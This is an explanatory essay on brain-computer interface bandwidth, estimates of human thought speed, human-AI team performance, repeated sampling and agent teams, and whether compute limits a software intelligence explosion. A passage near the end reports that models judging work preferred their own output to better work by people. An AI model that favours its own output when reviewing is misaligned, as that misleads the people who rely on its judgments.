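The company Paradromics reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its implant in sheep, far above anything in the table. According to Paradromics' *Think Fast*, researchers played sequences of tones, recorded neurons in the part of the brain that processes sound, and used a decoder to predict which tones the animal had heard. They then calculated how much information the predictions contained about the tones. The delay at the reported rate was 56 milliseconds, and with a delay of 11 milliseconds the rate was still above 100 bits per second.

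The test shows how much the implant can pick up about a sound reaching the sheep's brain. This is useful because a device that records more can decode speech with fewer errors and less delay. But the sheep weren't trying to communicate, so the test doesn't show that an animal or a person can choose what to say at 200 bits per second.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how many signals the device can record, how many different brain states a decoder can tell apart, and how fast a person can decide on something and confirm that they mean it. Recording more signals improves the other two, but with diminishing returns. For example, a decoder might detect that someone is considering three different words, but the person still has to pick one.

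Paradromics placed its implant in its first long-term human participant in June 2026. The company announced that by September she could answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone in her own words. The announcement doesn't include how fast she could communicate.

### Do people think at ten bits per second?

The benefit of a faster link depends on how fast people can produce something worth sending. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that human thought and behavior run at about 10 bits per second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can take in about 1.6 billion.

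Typing and speaking involve muscles, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which people mostly take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. He spent roughly as long studying the cube as turning it. If hands were the main limit, the turning should have taken much longer.

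Rates in memory contests are similar. One champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards at 17.7 bits per second, and another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. These are among the best performances in the world, so most people are presumably slower.

But Zheng and Meister also list figures well above 10 bits per second: 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, and 39 for speech. The speech figure is three times the one in the table above because it counts information in the sounds. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) notes that counting words instead gives about 13. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, interprets the same evidence as a limit of less than 50 bits per second. He sells implants, but his description fits the data better than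 a single figure of 10. If the true limit were 50, a perfect link could let a fast typist communicate up to five times faster.

### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

Zheng and Meister argue that many people are under an illusion when they feel they take in far more than 10 bits per second. A whole scene looks sharp and colorful at a glance, but only the center of our vision is sharp. We don't notice because we can point our eyes at anything we wonder about. Someone who stares at one letter on this page can read only a few letters on either side of it. People with photographic memories would be a better counterexample, but they should win every memory contest, and the champions still score around 10 bits per second. A 1970 report described one person who seemed to memorize random dots at 100 bits per second, but no second case has been confirmed.

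A stronger objection is that the brain might absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing a narrower range of angles. Learning that the angles cover 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only about two bits, so a visible change in the brain can require very little information. But this one example can't rule out that people absorb much more when they learn a language or get to know a face.

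The estimate also leaves out most of what the body does. Turning one side of a Rubik's cube involves dozens of muscles and constant corrections from touch, but the estimate counts it as a single choice. Including those corrections would give a much higher number. Jiang argues that such a slow stream of decisions can produce such complicated behavior because the spinal cord, practiced habits and the cube itself take care of the details. A paralyzed person controlling a robotic hand might need a fast link for those details, but someone asking an AI system a question doesn't need one.

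The most important objection for brain-computer links is that all these measurements come from people using their bodies. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, and Jiang accepts that nobody has measured it. Inner speech is the best-known candidate, but at 380 words a minute it is only about 2.4 times as fast as conversation. A link that captured every inner word would still leave people far slower than a computer, and would also capture words they had considered and rejected.

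### The case for merging with machines

Musk founded Neuralink mainly because he expects AI to leave people behind unless they can communicate with it much faster. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in an interview that Zheng and Meister quote. If people are slow mainly because they have to type or talk, a direct link would let a person and an AI system work almost as one mind. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years.

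The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy gives a more political argument in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He expected AI far beyond human ability within three to ten years of early 2024, and compares the gap between such systems and people to the gap between people and ants. He thinks slowing AI down would work only if every country and company took part, and he doubts they would. He also doesn't want humanity to hand over the future. He therefore proposes developing brain-computer links faster, so that some of the most capable minds in the future will have started out human.

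This argument can hold even if links make little economic difference, because McConaghy cares about who makes decisions as well as how much gets done. But it requires links to improve about as fast as AI does. In January 2026, well over a year after Musk's prediction, the best cursor result that Neuralink reported was still slightly above 10 bits per second. A million bits per second is also far more than a person could use to communicate in words, since it equals about 200,000 words of English text every second. A camera image could use that capacity.

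### The case against

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people already have most of what a link would provide. He used an estimate that the eye sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting that data. Sending in more through an implant would help little if understanding it is the slow step. A screen, keyboard and search engine also give people access to computers without brain surgery, which can cause bleeding and infection.

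Zheng and Meister make the same point about output, predicting that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. For paralyzed people who can still speak, they think voice commands would often be enough, because a robot that can guess the rest needs only a few words. This argument doesn't apply to someone like Harrell, whose speech is severely impaired and who can benefit enormously from an implant.

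Reading speed also makes it hard for people to keep pace with AI. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read at 28 to 45 bits per second, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. An AI model producing 67 tokens a second, the speed calculated earlier for one conversation on one H100, writes about 3,200 words a minute. That is six to nine times as fast as a person can read, and a company may run a million copies of the model. No plausible increase in a person's bit rate would let them follow all of that output. They could set goals and check samples, but managers of large organizations already do this by talking and reading.

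### How much a perfect link could add

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job. Suppose a fifth of a worker's time goes to input and output, such as typing, clicking and waiting for pages to appear, and the rest to thinking, meetings and physical tasks. A link that made input and output twice as fast would raise the worker's productivity by 11%, and one that made them instantaneous would raise it by 25%.

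In the growth model used earlier, a 25% gain for everyone in research would eventually make technology about 7% more advanced. Giving a million workers links that produce the same gain would add as much work as 250,000 extra workers. The world's population grows by that many people in about 32 hours.

The figure of one fifth is only an assumption. A programmer who spent half the day typing could in principle double their output, while a surgeon would gain almost nothing. The calculation also leaves out any change in the thinking. If an AI system took over some of the thinking, the gain could be far larger, but most of it would come from the AI system, and anyone with a keyboard could get it too. The link would add to that gain only if the person and the machine had to exchange information so often that typing was too slow.

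### Writing into the brain

A full merger would also require sending information into the brain, and progress on that has been slower. Implants that stimulate the retina now deserve a less harsh verdict than Zheng and Meister gave in 2024, when they wrote that every patient was still legally blind after decades of work. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a 378-pixel implant under the retina, used with camera glasses, for people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 participants they tested after a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters than before. The result is medically remarkable, but the implant restores only a small part of what a healthy eye does.

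Touch can also be partly restored. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returned movement and feeling to the hand of a person paralyzed in all four limbs.

Writing knowledge or skills into a brain would be much harder than writing in sensations. Each brain stores what it knows in its own pattern of connections, so there is no common format to copy. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of hearing her own mistakes. The same pattern of activity in someone else's brain would control a different pair of hands. Brain stimulation during practice might still help people learn faster.

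Researchers have also linked brains to each other. In *BrainNet* (2019), Andrea Stocco, Rajesh Rao and colleagues connected groups of three people who played a simplified Tetris. Two players could see where a falling block had to go, and each looked at one of two flashing lights to tell the third whether to rotate it. Electrodes on their scalps detected which light they were looking at, and a magnetic coil then made the third player see a flash for "yes" or nothing for "no". The five groups made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Each message contained at most one bit and took several seconds, so speaking would have been faster and more reliable.

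### Does a person with AI beat AI alone?

People can already work closely with AI through a screen, and experiments show whether a person and an AI system together do better than the AI alone. If they don't, a faster connection between them may not help.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI. This shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically significant.

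When people were better at a task than the AI system, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the team 90%. When the AI system was better, the team usually did worse than the AI system alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. People who are worse at a task also seem to be worse at judging when to overrule the machine. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although far fewer experiments tested creative tasks.

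*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found something similar in a randomized trial of 50 doctors. All of them diagnosed written cases using their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 92%. The doctors often didn't use the better answer available on their screens, so a faster link would have delivered the same advice to people who didn't follow it. Written cases favor a language model, though, because a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and examine.

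Joel Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, developers from the first trial seemed to finish about 18% sooner, though the margin of error included no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI, so the second trial probably missed some of the largest gains. Neither trial tested the AI tools working alone.

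All these experiments used AI systems much weaker than the best ones in late 2026. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, better AI will make person-and-AI teams more productive overall while shrinking the number of tasks on which the person adds anything. People could still contribute where they know things the AI system doesn't, such as what a patient is afraid of or what a customer will accept. They may also stay involved because the law or their employer requires someone to take responsibility, even if working together doesn't help them think faster.

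### Saying what we want

Even someone with a perfect link would have to know what to ask for. Suppose compute and data became so cheap that software could predict the physical world down to the last molecule. The scarce thing would then be an interface through which people could tell the software what they want. People want trees, health and fair prices, not particular arrangements of molecules. A model of every molecule in a garden needn't contain anything that corresponds to a tree, so someone would have to translate between what people want and what the model describes.

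None of the obvious ways to translate is complete. Nobody can define a tree in terms of molecules. A machine that learns from examples may draw the boundary differently than a person would. Rewarding it for good results works only if someone can recognize a good result, which is much of the original problem. The machine could translate for itself, but it would first have to understand the instruction to translate.

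One reply is that the first translation needn't be perfect, because people can try it, see what goes wrong and correct it. This works well for frequent mistakes, but badly for instructions that the machine follows correctly in nearly every case and gets wrong in a rare one that matters a great deal, because testers may never come across that case.

Today's language models have weakened part of the argument. They learned from text that people wrote, so they can interpret "oak tree" without anyone defining it. But what people ask for can still differ from what they would accept if they saw the result. A hospital manager might ask an AI system to shorten waiting times, and realize only when she reads the plan that she isn't willing to shorten appointments to do it. Sending the request a thousand times faster wouldn't have conveyed that, because she hadn't thought about it yet.

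A link might help a little here. Jiang notes that implants could pick up signs of surprise, error or hesitation before a person puts them into words, so the manager's system might detect her doubt as soon as she reached the relevant line. It would still have to ask her what the doubt was about, and she would need time to work out the answer.

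## Tests of what more compute and more copies add to AI systems

Extra compute can improve an AI system because its developer can train a better model or run more copies of an existing one. A faster brain link would let a person use the system more quickly without improving it.

### What training compute buys

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen before. As developers add training compute, loss falls along a fairly predictable curve:

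loss = floor + constant / compute^α

The floor is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.093 in small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about 1,700 times as much compute. An earlier estimate from DeepMind, 0.154, would lower that to about 90 times. Chess programs and weather forecasts had similarly diminishing returns. But a small drop in loss can matter a lot, because a model that predicts text slightly better can sometimes solve problems that its predecessor couldn't.

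Compute is also tied to data. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text

A developer with four times as much compute can train a model twice as large on twice as much text, provided that the text exists. With better software, the developer can reach the same ability using less compute. Researchers call this saving an efficiency gain, and multiply it by the actual compute:

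effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method matches an old one with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is three, as if the developer had three times as many chips.

### Separating compute from software

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a test score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute each year, and see how fast that amount of compute fell. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, so the results are erratic. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI mentions one estimate of a 30,000-fold reduction per year.

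Ho and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a statistical model to many AI systems at once, and estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. However, they assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result, and that efficiency might have grown at as little as a ninth of the estimated rate.

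Gundlach and colleagues used experiments instead. They trained small language models, undid the improvements of the past decade one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. The largest change was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to Transformers, which process many tokens at once. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a 76-fold gain, far short of 22,000.

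The missing gains seem to appear only at large scale. At a harder target, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. If the trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, which used around 10²² FLOP, switching to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between model size and the amount of text gave another 3.7-fold gain, and the other changes included in the estimate gave 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

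Software progress depends partly on compute. For a developer who never trained with more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. Small experiments can also miss a good idea whose benefits appear only in large ones. And if a company trains larger and larger models with the same design, its software appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, even without any new inventions.

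These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used about 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 models. A slightly different exponent would change the totals considerably. The experiments also leave out improvements since 2023 and most of the effect of better data.

### The share that comes from better data

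Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data directly by training small models with every combination of seven published recipes for building a language model and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to keep the most useful text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

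The two gains partly overlap. Multiplied, they would come to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han combined the newest recipe with the newest data, the gain was only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. They scored the models on fairly easy questions, and other tests might have favored different data. Filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

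Patel and Han think the main benefit of work on models was to make larger amounts of compute usable. For example, long training runs used to break down when the adjustments to the model's parameters became too large or too small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another example. The original Transformer could in principle read documents of any length, but long ones needed so much memory that the chips' arithmetic capacity sat almost entirely idle. Later designs reduced the memory needed.

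Ho points out that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better data may also explain this improvement, which is evidence that algorithmic progress is not only a side effect of larger computers.

### The falling price of a given ability

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% every three months, or 13-fold a year, slightly faster than the tenfold yearly fall MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed.

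*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI model did so for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

Better chips explain little of this. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so chips alone would have reduced the 30 cents to about 16 cents. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall by 1.49 leaves an almost ninefold yearly fall from other causes, mainly smaller and better-trained models, more efficient ways of running them, and perhaps lower profit margins.

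But some of those savings came from using more compute for training. A small model takes less compute to run, and developers can make it more capable by training it on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. According to Patel and Han, leading models go up to 100 times beyond that point. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which is called distillation. In an early case that Ho describes, the small model kept 97% of the large one's ability and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used for the large model.

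How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the test. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a set of competition problems. A cheap model that matches an older, expensive one on an exam may still be worse at work that the exam doesn't cover.

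### More attempts at the same problem

Once a model exists, its operator can spend more compute on each question, for example by letting the model think for longer. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

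The operator can also run many copies on the same question and keep the best answer, which is called repeated sampling. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 20 attempts will include a correct answer 64% of the time, and 100 attempts will 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, 100 attempts will include a correct answer only 1% of the time, and if it is zero, extra attempts don't help.

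In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated attempts at fixing bugs in real software. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The researchers could pick out the working fixes because the software came with automatic tests. On problems without such tests, they picked answers by majority vote or with a second model, but the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

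Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, either answer might win a vote among ten copies, but the wrong one is almost certain to win among 10,000.

An imperfect check has a similar problem when correct answers are rare. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the check lets through one wrong answer in 1,000, then about eleven answers will pass after 10,000 attempts, and ten of them will be wrong. The check therefore has to be more reliable when the problem is harder for the model.

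### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task among themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

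The teams worked in four ways. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, the agents had a lead agent but also had some direct discussion with each other.

| Type of task | Change in success rate, worst team structure | Change in success rate, best team structure |
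|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative to a single agent. In financial analysis, for example, a single agent succeeded on 35% of tasks, while a team with a lead agent succeeded on 63%.

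Financial questions suit a team because several agents can search different sources at once, whereas planning in *Minecraft* has to happen in order. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting agent did anything necessary, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

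Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. Mistakes could spread too. On one measure, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused, separate agents amplified errors 17-fold and teams with a lead agent 4.4-fold. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The experiment spread a fixed amount of compute over more agents. Companies that add agents usually add compute too, so they could see gains where Kim and colleagues saw losses. The models are also about a year behind today's best, and the experiment tested each model and team structure on only 20 software bugs.

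There may still be an efficient team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that built web applications. Teams of around eight used the fewest tokens per agent, while larger teams used more and spent more of their effort on coordination. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

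### Ten thousand agents and a proof

Far larger teams have succeeded in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That equals about a century of nonstop work by one agent. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

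Mathematicians dispute how much credit the agents deserve. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the agents had a head start in choosing an approach, which is often the hardest part to replace with more attempts. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of a case with no outside force. We also can't tell from one success with 10,000 agents whether 1,000 would have been enough.

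In its other large run, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. A mathematician with that success rate would spend most of a career on failed attempts, while OpenAI's failed attempts used only compute.

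Mathematics suits many copies of an AI system because a computer can check a proof. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step and accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, no matter who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. Agents can also split a theorem into smaller statements and prove them separately. Since the program checks each part, one agent's mistake doesn't spread to the others the way it could in Kim and colleagues' teams.

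About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, 2026). People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and a proof checker can't judge whether a theorem is interesting.

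### Work without an automatic check

Most paid work has no equivalent of a proof checker. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

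More copies of the 2025 agent would probably not have done as well. The agent could probably do a few easy projects almost every time and had hardly any chance at the rest, in which case extra attempts would have added very little. If it instead had a 2.5% chance on every project, 21 attempts at each would have produced an acceptable result for 41% of them, but a client would have had to look through 21 versions of each video to find the good one.

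Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index. Two Claude models did match a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

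In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. *Can AI automate Epoch?*, an October report by Hong and Greg Burnham, found that leading models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed at the more open-ended parts of the work. One small research organization ran these tests, and its standards may be higher than most employers'. But Mollick (2026) had a similar impression in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, yet still well behind people in important parts of many of them. He adds that simple errors no longer explain the gap, which makes it harder to describe.

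### A thousand copies with one blind spot

All copies of a model have the same parameters. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read during the task, and the random sampling of each token. If training left the model with a false belief or a poor sense of which findings matter, every copy has that fault.

If a model can solve ten of the hundred problems on an exam and has no chance at the other ninety, a thousand copies of it will still solve only ten. If a thousand people can also solve ten problems each, but which ten varies from person to person, together they will almost certainly solve all hundred.

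Real groups fall between these extremes. People who went to the same schools and read the same journals often make the same mistakes, while copies with different instructions can approach a problem quite differently. An operator can also combine models with different strengths. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Kenny Peng and colleagues found that on one popular set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

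Shared faults also make copies poor judges of one another. In Hong's test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model can't recognize better work, a thousand copies that review each other's drafts may agree on the wrong one. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't share the model's training.

### Replacing quality with quantity

People who expect a very large effect can point out that a lot of valuable work is checkable, or could be. Software has tests, engineers can simulate a circuit before they build it, and a laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds to its target. Where checking is easy, an operator with enough compute can get reliable results from a model with a mediocre success rate by making many attempts and keeping those that pass. Developers can also train the next model on the attempts that passed, so that it does better on a single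 attempt. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much this way, from games in which the rules decided the winner.

People who expect bottlenecks can reply that much of the economy looks more like the Remote Labor Index than like Lean. There is no quick test of whether a report is good, a decision is fair or a research question is useful, and experts may disagree. Better models have raised success rates on this kind of work, and training them may require examples of good work that are expensive to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that every job would need millions of recorded examples, and concludes that a shortage of data would slow such progress but not stop it.

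But making better models also took compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Ho's personal best guess for algorithmic progress, including better data, is about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings and tenfold growth is 3.3, so compute directly accounts for about 41% of the growth in effective compute, or between 29% and 70% across Ho's plausible range. Compute's full contribution is probably larger, since some of the algorithmic gains would not have appeared without larger training runs.

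## Evidence from AI companies' own research

AI companies use some of their research chips to run AI agents that write code and propose ideas, and others to run the experiments that test those ideas. Testing a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for days, whereas a proof checker needs very little computing power. In AI research, computing power therefore supplies the workers but also limits how many experiments they can run. This makes AI research the best available test of how much a large number of AI workers can add when something else stays scarce.

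AI research could also start a feedback loop. If AI agents make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more agents, which can improve the software further. If this keeps accelerating progress without more chips or people, it is called a software intelligence explosion. Even if software improved fast enough to sustain the loop, a shortage of chips for experiments might stall it.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

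Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question using data on AI companies' spending. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that AI did none of the research in those years, so they counted only people as researchers.

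If researchers become more expensive and compute becomes cheaper, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher, as far as the work allows. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

compute per employee = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 1, the company uses twice as much compute per employee. At 0.5 it uses only 41% more, and at zero it changes nothing, because each researcher needs a fixed amount.

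Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee. If that is right, people and compute can easily replace each other, and a company with plenty of AI researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

But methods that work in small AI models often fail in large ones, so researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. In a second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of such experiments a company could run. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number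 of experiments also grows.

Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, and the two versions lead to opposite interpretations of this trend. One uses the price of a given amount of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. When companies spend a larger share of their budgets on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it in place of something else. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. In that case, compute's share probably grew because companies couldn't do without it.

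A software intelligence explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1, because AI researchers can then multiply and keep speeding up progress, provided that their work improves software enough. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because, if that were so, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to set one off.

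The data are too weak to show which case is right. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year, which assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from above 1 to 0.89, though the margin of error includes 1. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

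### How high the ceiling might be

Even if experiments do set a ceiling, it may be high enough to allow a very large speed-up first. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He uses the constant-elasticity formula from growth models and gives researchers and compute equal weight. If the amount of compute stays fixed, progress in AI software speeds up by these factors:

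| Elasticity | 1,000 times as much research labor | 100,000 times as much | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment outside AI research range from about 0.45 to 0.87. A skeptic who applies them to AI research would expect progress to speed up by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. One estimate for US manufacturing, about 0.7, implies a limit of about sixfold.

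Davidson thinks these estimates are too low for AI research. Most measure effects within a year or so, before companies have reorganized around the new mix of labor and equipment. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more.

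He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling of ten would mean that trillions of superhuman researchers couldn't make software improve more than ten times faster, even though they could design better experiments, stop the failing ones early and speed up every piece of code. His most important argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and researchers would choose whichever one compute limits least. They might learn from much smaller experiments, build better tools around an existing model, or have models produce their own training data.

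Davidson adds that economists' estimates cover the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. However, greater ability raises the ceiling only if brilliant researchers learn more from each experiment, rather than just doing the work of several ordinary ones.

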